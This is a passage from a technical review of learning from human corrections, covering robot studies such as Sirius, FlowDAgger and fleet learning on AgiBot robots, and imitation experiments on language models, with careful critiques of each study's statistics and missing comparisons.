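Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging a tool, and two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. The main baseline was intervention-weighted regression (IWR), which also gives interventions extra weight but treats all other records alike. IWR therefore keeps the robot's mistakes in its training data and gives demonstrations a smaller share of the total weight. They report that Sirius did best on all four tasks after three rounds, beating earlier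 methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. Plain cloning on the data that Sirius had collected did much worse, so the weights contributed to the improvement as well as the data.

The real-robot results are less certain than the simulated ones. Each method had a single training run, and its score came from 32 trials of the checkpoint that did best in a short preliminary test. Each task also had only one operator.

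Further tests on the simulated tasks support this choice of weights. Success was highest when interventions made up half of the total training weight, and lower when their share was larger or smaller. It also fell when the actions before a takeover counted as ordinary robot actions.

In a longer version of *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) repeated the nut task with 12 students, only four of whom had controlled a robot remotely before. Each student gave 50 demonstrations and then supervised 150 runs. Policies trained on one student's demonstrations succeeded in 14.0% to 42.9% of trials, depending on the student. Policies trained on the same student's supervised runs as well succeeded in 44.8% to 72.7%.

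The students controlled the robot for about a third of the steps in the supervised runs. By the reported averages, that is roughly 9,000 steps per person, compared with 10,000 in the 50 demonstrations. The supervised runs therefore roughly doubled the amount of human control, and nobody tested what 50 more demonstrations from the same person would have done. The students also had to watch the robot during the other two thirds of the steps.

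A deployed robot keeps producing data, so its owner may eventually have to delete some. In the simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs, which was 15% of the data for the nut task and 30% for the tool task. They compared five rules for what to delete. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and reached 90% success in half as many passes through the data. Deleting the oldest runs, the newest runs, random runs or the runs with the most interventions all did worse than keeping everything.

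### Learning a small added correction

Xu and colleagues' best method leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a second network to adjust its commands. In simplified notation, the robot carries out

$$a = a_{\text{base}}(s) + \Delta_\phi(s, f)$$

where a_base is the action from the original policy, f is a series of readings from a force sensor, and Δ_φ is the *residual*, the adjustment that the second network has learned. The original policy plans a path about once a second, and the residual adjusts it 50 times a second.

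The operator adjusts the robot's motion by pushing on a handle at the end of the arm while the policy keeps running, so the system records how far she moved the arm away from the policy's path. The arm gives way by about a centimetre for every 10 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a litre of water. She can feel the motion the policy is commanding, and control doesn't change suddenly.

A network trained only on these pushes would have no examples of when to leave the policy alone, so in the book task Xu and colleagues labelled every moment without a push as an adjustment of zero. In their other task, fitting a belt around two pulleys, the operator held the handle throughout 15 of the 50 corrected runs, and they treated everything she did in those runs as a correction, however small. During training, they also sampled the moments just after the start of each correction four times as often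 as other moments. Success fell when they did the same for the moments just before a correction, which is consistent with Sirius giving those moments no weight.

The original policies were trained on 150 demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates over 20 trials after 50 corrected runs. The middle two rows average several ways of collecting corrections, and the last row uses the handle.

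| Training method | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 20% |
| Retrained from scratch on old data and corrections | 38% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on corrections only | 10% | 5% |
| Residual with force sensing | 100% | 70% |

Retraining produced steady movements, but the old demonstrations outnumbered the corrections and the policy barely changed. With the fine-tuned policy, the robot moved erratically and soon reached unfamiliar states, for example by inserting its fingers too high above the book.

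Only the residual could use the force sensor, so the last row doesn't show that a residual is better than retraining in general. Retraining and fine-tuning kept the original network, which had no input for force. Without force sensing, the residual got through the earlier stages of the book task in 70% of trials but completed the task in only 35%, slightly less often than the original policy. The last stage requires a firm push to make the book stand, and the operator's positions alone don't show how hard she pushed.

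Xu and colleagues also tried each residual with and without the original policy's action as an input. Including that action raised the success rate from 75% to 100% on the book task but lowered it from 70% to 25% on the belt task. They report the better version for each task, so an engineer who had to choose in advance might get a worse result.

Contrary to the logic of DAgger, updating the residual in stages worked worse than training it once. Updating it after 20 corrected runs and then after every ten more gave a policy that failed every trial of the book task, while training once on 50 runs collected with the original policy gave one that succeeded every time. The staged policy became less stable with each update, so the operator had to make larger and larger corrections. This was one sequence of updates on one task, and in several other studies in this section, policies improved over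 repeated rounds.

### Steering a frozen policy through its noise

Diffusion policies and similar ones generate actions from random noise, so the same policy can produce different actions in the same state. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy's weights unchanged and corrects it by training a small network to choose the noise.

Operators can show the robot an action, but they can't say which noise would have produced it. FlowDAgger has to work that out by running the policy backwards. The policy starts with noise x₀ = w and takes K steps, usually about ten, of size Δt = 1/K:

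$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, v(x_k, t_k, s)$$

Here v is the direction and speed that the network computes at each step, t_k is the time at step k, and the last value, x_K, is the action. To undo a step, we need the x_k that satisfies

$$x_k = x_{k+1} - \Delta t\, v(x_k, t_k, s)$$

The unknown x_k is on both sides of the equation, so FlowDAgger starts with x_{k+1} as a guess, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats this five times.

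For example, suppose the action is a single number, v is three times the current value, and Δt is 0.1. A forward step takes 1 to 1.3. To undo it, the first calculation gives 1.3 − 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.91, the second gives 1.3 − 0.3 × 0.91 = 1.027, and the fifth gives 0.999, very close to the original 1. If we stopped at the first calculation in each of ten steps, the errors would build up and we would recover only 39% of the original number.

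This calculation turns each correction into a pair of a state s and a noise target w*. The small network, g_φ, then learns to predict the target from the state:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,w^*)}\left[\lVert g_\phi(s) - w^* \rVert^2\right]$$

Half of the training data comes from the corrections and half from the robot's own successful runs, where the target is the noise the robot used in each state. Murray and colleagues include the successful runs because a network trained only on a few corrections would overfit to them.

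They compared methods on twelve simulated tasks with the general-purpose robot policy π₀.₅. Each method received 50 additional runs per task:

| Method | What training changes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | 53% |
| Full fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations | all weights | 71% |
| LoRA-DAgger, on corrections | a compact adjustment to the weights | 68% |
| Residual-DAgger, on corrections | an addition to the action | 64% |
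| DSRL, on rewards from trial and error | the noise | 55% |
| FlowDAgger, on corrections | the noise | 78% |

FlowDAgger did best on eight of the twelve tasks. DSRL steers the same noise but learns from whether the robot succeeded, and 50 runs gave it little to learn from. The residual, which did so well for Xu and colleagues, did worse here than full fine-tuning. It had no force sensor in this comparison, and on some tasks its success rate rose and then collapsed during training. It came out ahead on locking a door, where Murray and colleagues think a small, constant offset was enough.

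Accurate inversion was essential. On an assembly task, the original policy succeeded 64% of the time. Training on noise targets from the one-calculation shortcut lowered success to 59%, while targets from the five-calculation method raised success to 87%. The full inversion took about half a second per correction.

FlowDAgger can only choose actions that the original policy can produce. If an operator demonstrates a movement far outside that range, the inversion finds the nearest movement within it. In that case the owner has to change the policy's weights or collect more ordinary data.

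### Whole runs or only the interventions

A corrected run contains the operator's interventions and the parts the policy controlled. Two studies from 2026 tested whether to train on both, and each included a task of folding a cardboard box.

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) began with a policy that had been pretrained on many tasks but couldn't fold the box at all. Fine-tuning on ten hours of box-folding demonstrations raised its score to only 24%. The policy seemed to have learned the sequence of steps but did poorly on the small adjustments between them. They then collected corrections in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours. After each round, they continued training the latest policy on a mixture of 80% data from before the round, 10% new interventions and 10% data from the rest of the new runs.

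This mixture gives extra weight to the interventions. They made up about 30% of the new data in the first round, so each intervention step came up in training 2.3 times as often as a step from the rest of the run. In the second round they made up 15%, so the ratio rose to 5.7.

Allshire and colleagues found the mixture better than training on either whole runs or interventions alone, but they give no figures. They had recorded the old demonstrations inside a white-walled cage and the corrections outside it. With interventions alone, the policy could learn to use the background as a false cue, for example by making recovery movements whenever it saw no cage. The rest of each new run shows ordinary folding outside the cage, which breaks that link. So part of the benefit may come from the change of background and might not appear if the old and new data were recorded in the same place.

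*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar comparison. A two-armed mobile robot first learned from 393 demonstrations of folding a box and 261 of hanging up a jacket, which people performed with handheld grippers. An operator then corrected the robot until she had 60 successful runs per task, and did the same again with the retrained policy. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy from scratch, sampling all records with equal probability. The table shows average progress through the stages of the two tasks, over 20 trials per task.

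| Training data | Before corrections | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations and whole robot runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Human demonstrations and interventions only | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| Whole robot runs only | – | – | 73.4% |

In both studies, keeping the rest of the run worked better than training on interventions alone. In Pixel-UMI, though, the interventions produced most of the improvement, and training on whole runs was only 3 points better after the first round. The robot's own actions were also worth keeping in that study because the corrected runs were the first data with real commands. The handheld grippers had recorded positions but not the commands a robot needs to press on cardboard.

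These studies don't settle how much extra weight interventions should get. Allshire and colleagues preferred giving them extra weight over training on whole runs with equal weight, and the Sirius experiments also favored extra weight. But Pixel-UMI improved greatly with equal weight, the only weighting it tested. Neither Allshire and colleagues nor Pixel-UMI reports the effect of training without the robot's last actions before a takeover, though the Sirius and Xu experiments suggest that this would help.

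The last row of the table shows that the policy lost only about 6 points without the human demonstrations. The demonstrations still mattered, since the operator could collect successful robot runs only because the first policy already moved in roughly the right way. By then the robot also had 120 complete runs of each task, which, unlike a set of short interventions, covered the parts it already did well.

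### Loss of old skills

A neural network uses the same weights for many states and tasks, so a change that fixes one behaviour can damage another. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. ALVINN's trouble with curves after a long straight road was an early case. If old data have a share of zero in the loss at the start of this section, a change that improves the fit to the corrections lowers the loss even if it ruins every old skill.

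Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on corrections can worsen a policy's performance even on the task the operator corrected. A correction covers only a few seconds of a run, and the robot still has to do the rest.

Of the studies in this section, only the one by Murray and colleagues measured how training on one task affected performance on others. They used each method to train the policy on a simulated hammering task, then tested it on five tasks that the original policy could already do.

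| Method | Hammering | Average of five old tasks | Worst old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 96% | 88% |
| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% | 56% |
| Residual-DAgger | 56% | 69% | 8% |
| LoRA-DAgger | 68% | 30% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 80% | 2% | 0% |

Full fine-tuning made the policy twice as good at hammering, almost as large an improvement as FlowDAgger's, but the policy lost nearly all its other skills. An engineer who tested only hammering would have missed that loss.

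Leaving the original weights alone reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Residual-DAgger also keeps them fixed, yet its success on a pushing task fell from 96% to 8%, while FlowDAgger's fell to 56%. A small network trained only on hammering still produces some output when the robot is doing something else, and that output can spoil a good action. If the owner knows which task the robot is doing, she can easily restore the original policy by switching the small network off for tasks it wasn't trained on. After full fine-tuning, she would need a saved copy of the old weights to restore it.

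The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage because all 50 of its demonstrations were of hammering. Mixing in data from the old tasks might help, but this test doesn't show how well that works. The box-folding study doesn't show it either. It kept 80% old data, but those data were also of box folding, and the reported scores cover only that task. Many owners couldn't mix in old data anyway, because companies often release a robot policy without its training data. FlowDAgger avoids this problem because it needs only the policy and new runs.

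### How many corrections each study used

The table lists the corrections each study collected per task. Success means completing the task, except for the Pixel-UMI and box-folding tasks, where the scores measure progress through their stages.

| Study | Task | Corrections | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Picking up a block | 5 runs | 73% | 90% |
| | Stacking glassware | 5 runs | 26% | 76% |
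| | Moving a slider | 5 runs | 36% | 66% |
| | Stacking Jenga blocks | 5 runs | 76% | 86% |
| | Pushing a button | 10 runs | 60% | 73% |
| | Pulling a wire | 10 runs | 40% | 70% |
| | Packing a toolbox | 10 runs | 13% | 80% |
| | Inserting a plug | 20 runs | 60% | 72% |
| Xu and colleagues | Standing books up | 50 runs | 40% | 100% |
| | Fitting a belt | 50 runs | 20% | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues, Pixel-UMI | Folding a box and hanging a jacket (average) | 120 runs per task | 7% | 80% |
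| Liu and colleagues, Sirius | Simulated nut task, 12 people | 150 runs per person | 14–43% | 45–73% |
| Allshire and colleagues | Folding a box | 1–1.5 hours per round | 24% | higher, no figure given |

The original Sirius experiments don't fit in this table because they counted steps instead of runs. Over three rounds, the operator's interventions totaled as many steps as the original demonstrations.

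The researchers chose these counts, and most of the studies didn't look for the smallest number that would work. The number of corrections is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. Five runs raised success by 50 points at stacking glassware, while 20 runs raised it by only 12 points on the plug task. FlowDAgger's counts are low partly because it started from a large policy pretrained on many tasks, which often needed only steering towards something it could already do.

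Some of the smaller gains could also be due to chance. Murray and colleagues ran 30 trials per policy, so the 72% reported for the plug isn't possible and is probably 70% or 73%. On the Jenga task, successes rose only from 23 to 26. On the toolbox task they rose from 4 to 24, which chance can't plausibly explain. Full fine-tuning with the same number of additional runs reached 19 successes on the toolbox task, equalled FlowDAgger on the button and did slightly better on the Jenga blocks, so the simpler method may be good enough for a robot that has only one task.

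## Reports from robots and vehicles in use

In most robot experiments so far, one operator corrected one robot. A company that runs many robots can pool the corrections from all of them, train a single policy on them and send it to every robot. Four reports from November 2025 to October 2026 describe policies that kept learning from robots at work, in two cases from a whole fleet. Three of the reports have authors from the companies that make the robots or their policies, and most of the success rates come from arranged trials rather than customers' use.

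### How a fleet records its corrections

The largest fleet, in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, had 96 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the robots on five tabletop tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone with its accessories into a box. For each task, they first cloned a policy from demonstrations, then corrected it, and finally let it learn from the robots' own runs.

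In the correction stage, a person watched each robot and took over when they judged it necessary, as in HG-DAgger. The system recorded 30 actions a second and labeled each as the robot's or the person's. It stored the whole recording if the run succeeded.

The policy predicts a chunk of 30 actions at a time. A chunk that starts at step t becomes a training target only if

$$\prod_{k=t}^{t+29} m_k = 1$$

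where m_k is 1 if the person supplied the action at step k and 0 if the robot did. A single robot action makes the product zero. Without this rule, a chunk that straddled a takeover would begin with the actions that made the person step in, and the policy would learn to make the mistake and then repair it. Sirius ignores the robot's last actions before a takeover for the same reason.

The rule also discards short corrections. A two-second takeover contains 60 human actions, which form 31 complete chunks, but a 0.9-second correction forms none unless the run ends with it. Yu and colleagues also dropped the first few chunks of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly.

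Yu and colleagues then noticed that 5% to 10% of the training samples had unusually high losses, and excluded those with the highest losses from each update. An operator's mistakes can cause high losses, as they did with ALVINN. But a correct action in an unfamiliar situation also has a high loss, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a high loss doesn't prove an action was wrong.

All the robots on a task sent their corrections to the same training computers, which updated one policy and regularly passed the new weights to the servers that computed every robot's actions. No robot had to wait for the others, which matters in a large fleet because robots pause for resets and repairs at different times. Using the recorded timings of the later 96-robot run, Yu and colleagues calculated that waiting for every robot before each update would have cut the number of runs by two-thirds.

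### What the corrections achieved

The table shows success rates after each stage. Each policy ran 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. The last column shows the success rates of six people who controlled the robots remotely for 20 trials each per task.

| Task | Demonstrations only | After corrections | After the robots' own runs | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
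| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

The full method gained 61 points over demonstrations alone, and about 45 of those came in the correction stage. By then the policies succeeded about as often as the human operators did.

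These corrections took a lot of human work, however. People controlled the robots for 40% to 75% of the time in the data from this stage, which contained between 148 and 978 successful runs per task. For packing a phone, which takes two to three minutes, this adds up to at least 19 hours of human control. Yu and colleagues didn't test a policy trained on the same amount of additional ordinary demonstrations, so the 45 points combine the effect of having much more human data with the effect of collecting it in the right states.

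Corrections from a single robot raised success from 35.8% to 85.8% at arranging flowers and from 65.0% to 76.7% at folding T-shirts, and made no difference at packing phones. But they lowered success from 15.8% to 0.8% on the charger task and from 63.3% to 1.7% on the stool task. With four robots, the same procedure raised success to 59.2% on the charger task and 80.0% on the stool task. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policies that got worse had adapted too closely to one robot and one operator. Forgetting may also have contributed, because these updates used only the corrections as targets. Xu and colleagues' book-shelving policy also got worse when they fine-tuned it on corrections alone.

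The comparison of fleet sizes can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because each robot ran for the same time, so larger fleets supplied more data. More robots didn't always help. On the stool task, success fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16, the largest fleet in the correction stage. One explanation Yu and colleagues consider is that people couldn't supervise so many robots properly.

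### Learning from the fleet's own successes

All 96 robots worked together only in the last stage, when they completed 9,834 phone-packing runs in one working day. Nobody corrected them, although people still reset the tables and marked each run as a success or a failure. The rise from 79.2% to 98.3% on this task, which the paper's abstract highlights, therefore involved no new corrective demonstrations, though the starting policy had needed many.

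In this stage, successful runs supplied the actions to copy and failed runs determined which of them to practise. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searched the successful runs for the ten most similar stretches, comparing camera images and joint positions, and extended each stretch by a second on both sides. It then updated the weight w of each successful chunk i:

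$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + o_i$$

Here o_i is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside one of those stretches. Training draws chunks in proportion to their weights. A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. After one failure, its weight is 1.44 if it lies wholly inside a stretch and 0.44 if it lies wholly outside, so training draws the first about three times as often. If the same chunk lay wholly inside a stretch for every failure, its weight would approach 8.3.

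With 16 robots, this selection raised packing success from 79.2% to 86.7%. When Yu and colleagues instead gave all successful chunks equal weight, success fell to 64.2%. A robot succeeds mostly at things it can already do, so copying all its successes equally gives it little practice at the difficult steps. With only four robots, even the full method lowered success to 50.8%.

### Updating a policy during a session

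Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, tried to get useful training from much less human control. Their system, TIDE, trains a policy while the robot works, and the robot switches to a new version after every five successful runs. They tested it on a two-armed robot with four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. Each session took less than an hour, including the training.

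TIDE also discards chunks that mix human and robot actions, but it keeps those that come entirely from the robot. The policy receives a label for each remaining chunk's source as an extra input, so it can learn from both kinds of action without treating them as interchangeable. When the robot works alone, this input is always set to "human".

The screwdriver session contained 41 successful runs and 21.6 minutes of movement. The operator was in control for 3.69% of that time, or about 48 seconds. Gu and colleagues then ran the policy 20 times without help and scored each run on two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it.

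| Training data from the session | Milestones reached, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Human and robot chunks, with source labels | 32 |
| Human chunks only | 27 |
| Human and robot chunks, without labels | 26 |

The order is plausible, but a difference of five or six milestones could be due to chance, and Gu and colleagues didn't repeat the sessions to see how much the results vary.

They also compared TIDE with the same amount of data from new ordinary demonstrations, a control missing from the fleet study. TIDE made more progress on all four tasks. For the screwdriver task, matching the data would require more than 20 minutes of continuous human control, compared with 48 seconds of corrections. The operator still had to watch the robot for the rest of the session.

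### Corrections combined with reinforcement learning

Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot policies, combined corrections with reinforcement learning in a method called RECAP. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the outcome of its actions, such as whether the task succeeded, so the policy can also learn from failed runs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP in *π∗0.6* to train robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

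RECAP trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If it predicts 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts another 30, the robot has done 70 steps' worth of work in 50, so its actions were 20 steps better than expected. Actions that exceed expectations by more than a threshold set for the task get the label "positive" and the others "negative". The policy learns from both, with the label as an input, and the robot then runs with the label set to "positive". Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that the operator was right.

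In measurements reported by Amin and colleagues, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half on their hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry. They also state that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These claims show that the system can keep working outside short trials. But we can't tell from a running time how many drinks were spoiled, and there is no earlier policy to compare it with.

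Amin and colleagues list no comparison policy that learned from corrections by cloning alone, so the gain can't be divided exactly, but the two measured results allow a rough inference. If a policy's failure rate falls from 40% to 20%, successes per hour rise by only a third, assuming each attempt takes as long as before. To double them, the robot must also finish each attempt in a third less time. Halving the failure rate is enough to double successes per hour only if the robot originally failed at least two-thirds of the time.

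Amin and colleagues don't expect much of that extra speed to come from corrections. They think takeovers disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality even among experts, and mainly help with fixing large mistakes and finding any approach that works. Any gain in speed probably comes more from reinforcement learning. The original demonstrations still mattered because they produced the policy that made the first attempts.

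Wang, Li and colleagues provide a more direct comparison in *Learning while Deploying* (2026). They trained one policy for eight tasks on a fleet of 16 AgiBot robots. Four tasks involved restocking shelves and fridges. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each. Each method that learned from new runs had four hours with the fleet, which produced about 60 robot-hours of data. The table shows average scores on the four long tasks.

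| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Cloning from demonstrations | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues' version of RECAP | 0.77 |
| Their own reinforcement learning, on existing data only | 0.79 |
| The same method after four hours with the fleet | 0.91 |

Cloning had therefore reached about three-quarters of the final score before the fleet collected anything new. HG-DAgger added 0.05 of the remaining 0.23. That gain can't be attributed to corrections alone, because this version of HG-DAgger trained on the fleet's successful runs as well as on takeovers. The full method also received corrections, but it stored them as ordinary experience and judged them by whether the run succeeded. Wang and colleagues didn't list a version of the full method without corrections, so the corrections' share of its gain is unknown.

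The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 95% over all eight tasks, but for the long tasks this figure averages the points evaluators gave each step, rather than counting the runs that succeeded. A step earned 1 point, half a point if it had a small flaw or needed a single retry, and otherwise zero. A robot that completes five of six steps perfectly but fails the last by spilling the tea scores 0.83.

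Yu and colleagues also tested an adapted version of RECAP with a single round of improvement. It raised their average from 81.0% to 85.8%, while their own method reached 97.3%. But for packing phones, RECAP had only 458 new runs to learn from, compared with 9,834 for their method, so the results are weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

### Missing comparisons and unnoticed faults

An operator who reports only that her robots improved after an update can't tell which part of the update helped. Gu and colleagues compared TIDE, which updates the policy during a session, with leaving the original policy unchanged for a session of the same length and training afterwards on the corrections collected. The final policies were almost equally good. TIDE completed the same number of screwdriver runs, one more out of 20 on each towel task and two more on the chain. A before-and-after report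 could have credited the whole improvement to updating during the session, when nearly all of it came from the data. A company could run a similar check by leaving some robots, chosen at random, on the old policy.

The number of interventions is also an unreliable measure of faults. Gu and colleagues found that the operator intervened less as the screwdriver session went on, but they warn that this doesn't measure how well the robot would do alone or prove that learning caused the change. She may have become tired or more tolerant. In a growing fleet, each person may have more robots to watch and so miss more mistakes. TIDE and the correction stage of the fleet study kept only successful runs, so anyone who later searched the training data for faults would miss the runs that failed.

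Some faults never lead to an intervention because the supervisor has the same habit as the policy. Suppose a company clones a driving policy from people who roll through stop signs. If the car's supervisor also does this, she won't take over, and the log will show no fault at these junctions. To find the problem, the company would have to check the car's recorded speed at each stop line against the traffic rules. It could then add recordings of drivers who stopped fully and remove recordings of those who didn't.

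Hardware changes can raise a fleet's average success rate even when the policy hasn't improved. During the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts and others failed in most, although all ran the same policy. Suppose eight robots in a fleet of ten succeed 90% of the time and the other two 40%, for an average of 80%. If the company removes those two for repair in the week it installs a new policy, the average rises to 90% even if the new policy is no better. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by testing every policy on the same two robots. To rule it out, a company that reports only fleet averages would need to publish results for each robot, along with the dates of repairs and software updates.

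## Experiments on language models trained by imitation

Companies that correct robots have to pay people to watch the robots, but developers of language models can often use a stronger model as the expert and collect thousands of corrections without a human operator. Their experiments are therefore more like the simulations that used programmed experts, and carry the same risk that the learner copies the expert's odd habits.

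### Fine-tuning as behaviour cloning

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on prompts paired with good responses, which may come from people or from another model. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, this is behaviour cloning. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses these definitions and writes the probability of a response y to a prompt x as

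$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. Fine-tuning raises the logarithm of this probability for the example responses, which is the same as lowering the log loss on each of their tokens.

Suppose a user asks how many seconds there are in 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the model begins by writing that this is 320 minutes. Every later token is now conditioned on that number. The model may correctly multiply it by 60 and answer 19,200, although the right answer is 12,000. If the expert never writes "320 minutes", there is no demonstration of how to continue from it. Researchers who study text generation call this mismatch between the expert's text and the model's own *exposure bias*. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the εT² bound to exposure bias in models that operate websites.

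A language model can't delete what it has written, so it can only correct a mistake by adding something like "No, 3 hours is 180 minutes". *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls such words "recovery tokens" and argues that a model should be able to produce them when its reasoning goes wrong. Polished example answers contain few of them because they contain few mistakes to correct, just as recordings of a careful driver show few recoveries from drifting.

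*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that the usual loss also gives every token in a response the same weight, whether it belongs to a decisive action or to filler. If the correction takes up five tokens of a 2,000-token response, it gets 0.25% of that response's weight. Robot researchers had a similar problem when long demonstrations far outweighed short interventions in the training data.

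### Many correct answers

The comparison with driving fails because a question can have a huge number of good answers. If the expert writes "12,000 seconds" and the model writes "The answer is 12,000 seconds", their answers differ from the first token, but both are right. Counting disagreements as errors is therefore as uninformative here as it was for steering angles.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that a learner should aim to give one good answer, not to match how often the expert gives each good answer. They treat the whole response as a single action. They also assume that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a small class, instead of assuming that the expert's policy does. When the expert is always right, their assumption is strictly weaker.

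Training that maximises the probability of the demonstrations can fail under this weaker assumption. In one example, there is a single question with 20 possible answers and two candidate rules. The true rule accepts 11 answers and the false rule accepts 10, and the expert always gives the only answer that both accept. The learner must choose one rule and then pick at random among the answers that rule accepts. Each demonstration has probability 1/10 under the false rule and 1/11 under the true rule, so training selects the false rule however many demonstrations there are. The learner then answers correctly one time in ten.

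A real network could copy the expert's answer here, so the example doesn't show that fine-tuning usually fails. Joshi and colleagues also prove that more flexible learners, which can copy the answers to questions they have seen, may still fail on new ones. In both cases the demonstrations identify some good answers but no bad ones. Joshi and colleagues give a different learning method. The number of demonstrations it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules and doesn't depend on how many answers are correct.

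### An expert that takes over partway through

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies takeovers to models that fix software bugs. Such a model works in turns, reading files, running commands and editing code, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. A task can take up to 80 turns, and a mistake in one turn affects both the code and the text that the model reads afterwards.

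They collected each correction as follows:

1. The student model starts on a bug.
2. At a turn chosen at random between 0 and 30, an expert model takes over and works until the end. The program rewrites the earlier turns in the expert's format, but doesn't tell the expert that another model produced them.
3. If the final code fails the project's tests, the researchers discard the run. They also discard runs with obvious loops, such as the same action three times in a row.
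4. The student trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns stay in the text as context, but the loss ignores them.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for the bug without success. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

Under DAgger, the expert would have given one action for each of the student's states. Letting the expert finish the attempt loses DAgger's guarantee, but it produces a complete attempt on which the tests can be run.

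The larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already learned from 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how many of the 500 bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified it fixed after further training. (The score for 2,000 ordinary runs follows from a difference that Lauffer and colleagues report.)

| Further training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 ordinary expert runs | 34.4% |
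| 3,000 ordinary expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 ordinary runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 ordinary runs | 40.0% |

The model trained on the mixture that included corrections fixed 23 more bugs than one trained on nearly the same number of ordinary runs alone. It also fixed 15 more than a model trained on 3,000 ordinary runs. Mixing the two kinds of runs worked better than using either alone, as WARM-STAGGER's combination did in theory.

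The size of the advantage is uncertain. If we treat the two scores as independent samples of 500 bugs, the 4.6-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, though the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because both models faced the same bugs. Scores also depend on the evaluation set-up. An earlier model that learned from about 5,000 ordinary runs had a published score of 40.2%, but Lauffer and colleagues measured it at 36.4%. Their best model, trained on about as much data in total, scored 40.0% on their set-up. This like-for-like comparison favours corrections, but the 3.6-point gap is slightly smaller than the 3.8-point difference between the two measurements of the earlier model.

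Details of the training mattered as much as the corrections. When the loss included the student's own turns, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, barely better than the original student. Sirius, by contrast, benefited from keeping most of the robot's own actions. The filter for loops removed 45 runs, under 4% of the total, but leaving them in lowered the score to 36.4%. All of those runs had passed the tests, so passing didn't guarantee a good demonstration. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, a smaller student with 7 billion parameters improved from 13.3% to 17% with the filter but scored 11% without it.

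Lauffer and colleagues also conclude that later takeovers help more, but the scores of their three models differed by at most 1.6 points, or eight bugs. They trained each model on 372 corrected and 372 ordinary runs. The models scored 31.0% with takeovers in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% with takeovers in turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% with takeovers in turns 16 to 30. None did much better than the original student. Later takeovers plausibly start from less familiar states, since the researchers found that the student's runs grew less like the expert's after about turn 10.

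### A teacher that scores every token

*On-policy distillation* gives the student feedback on every token it writes. The student answers a prompt, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens at that point. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the penalty for token t is

$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

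If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the penalty is −0.47, which is a reward. The average penalty over the student's own tokens is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models differ. It is zero only when they behave identically.

As in DAgger, the expert evaluates the states that the learner reaches. But a teacher model can evaluate every state in a response in one pass, whereas a person would have to consider them one at a time. The student also generates new responses at every training step instead of reusing a growing dataset.

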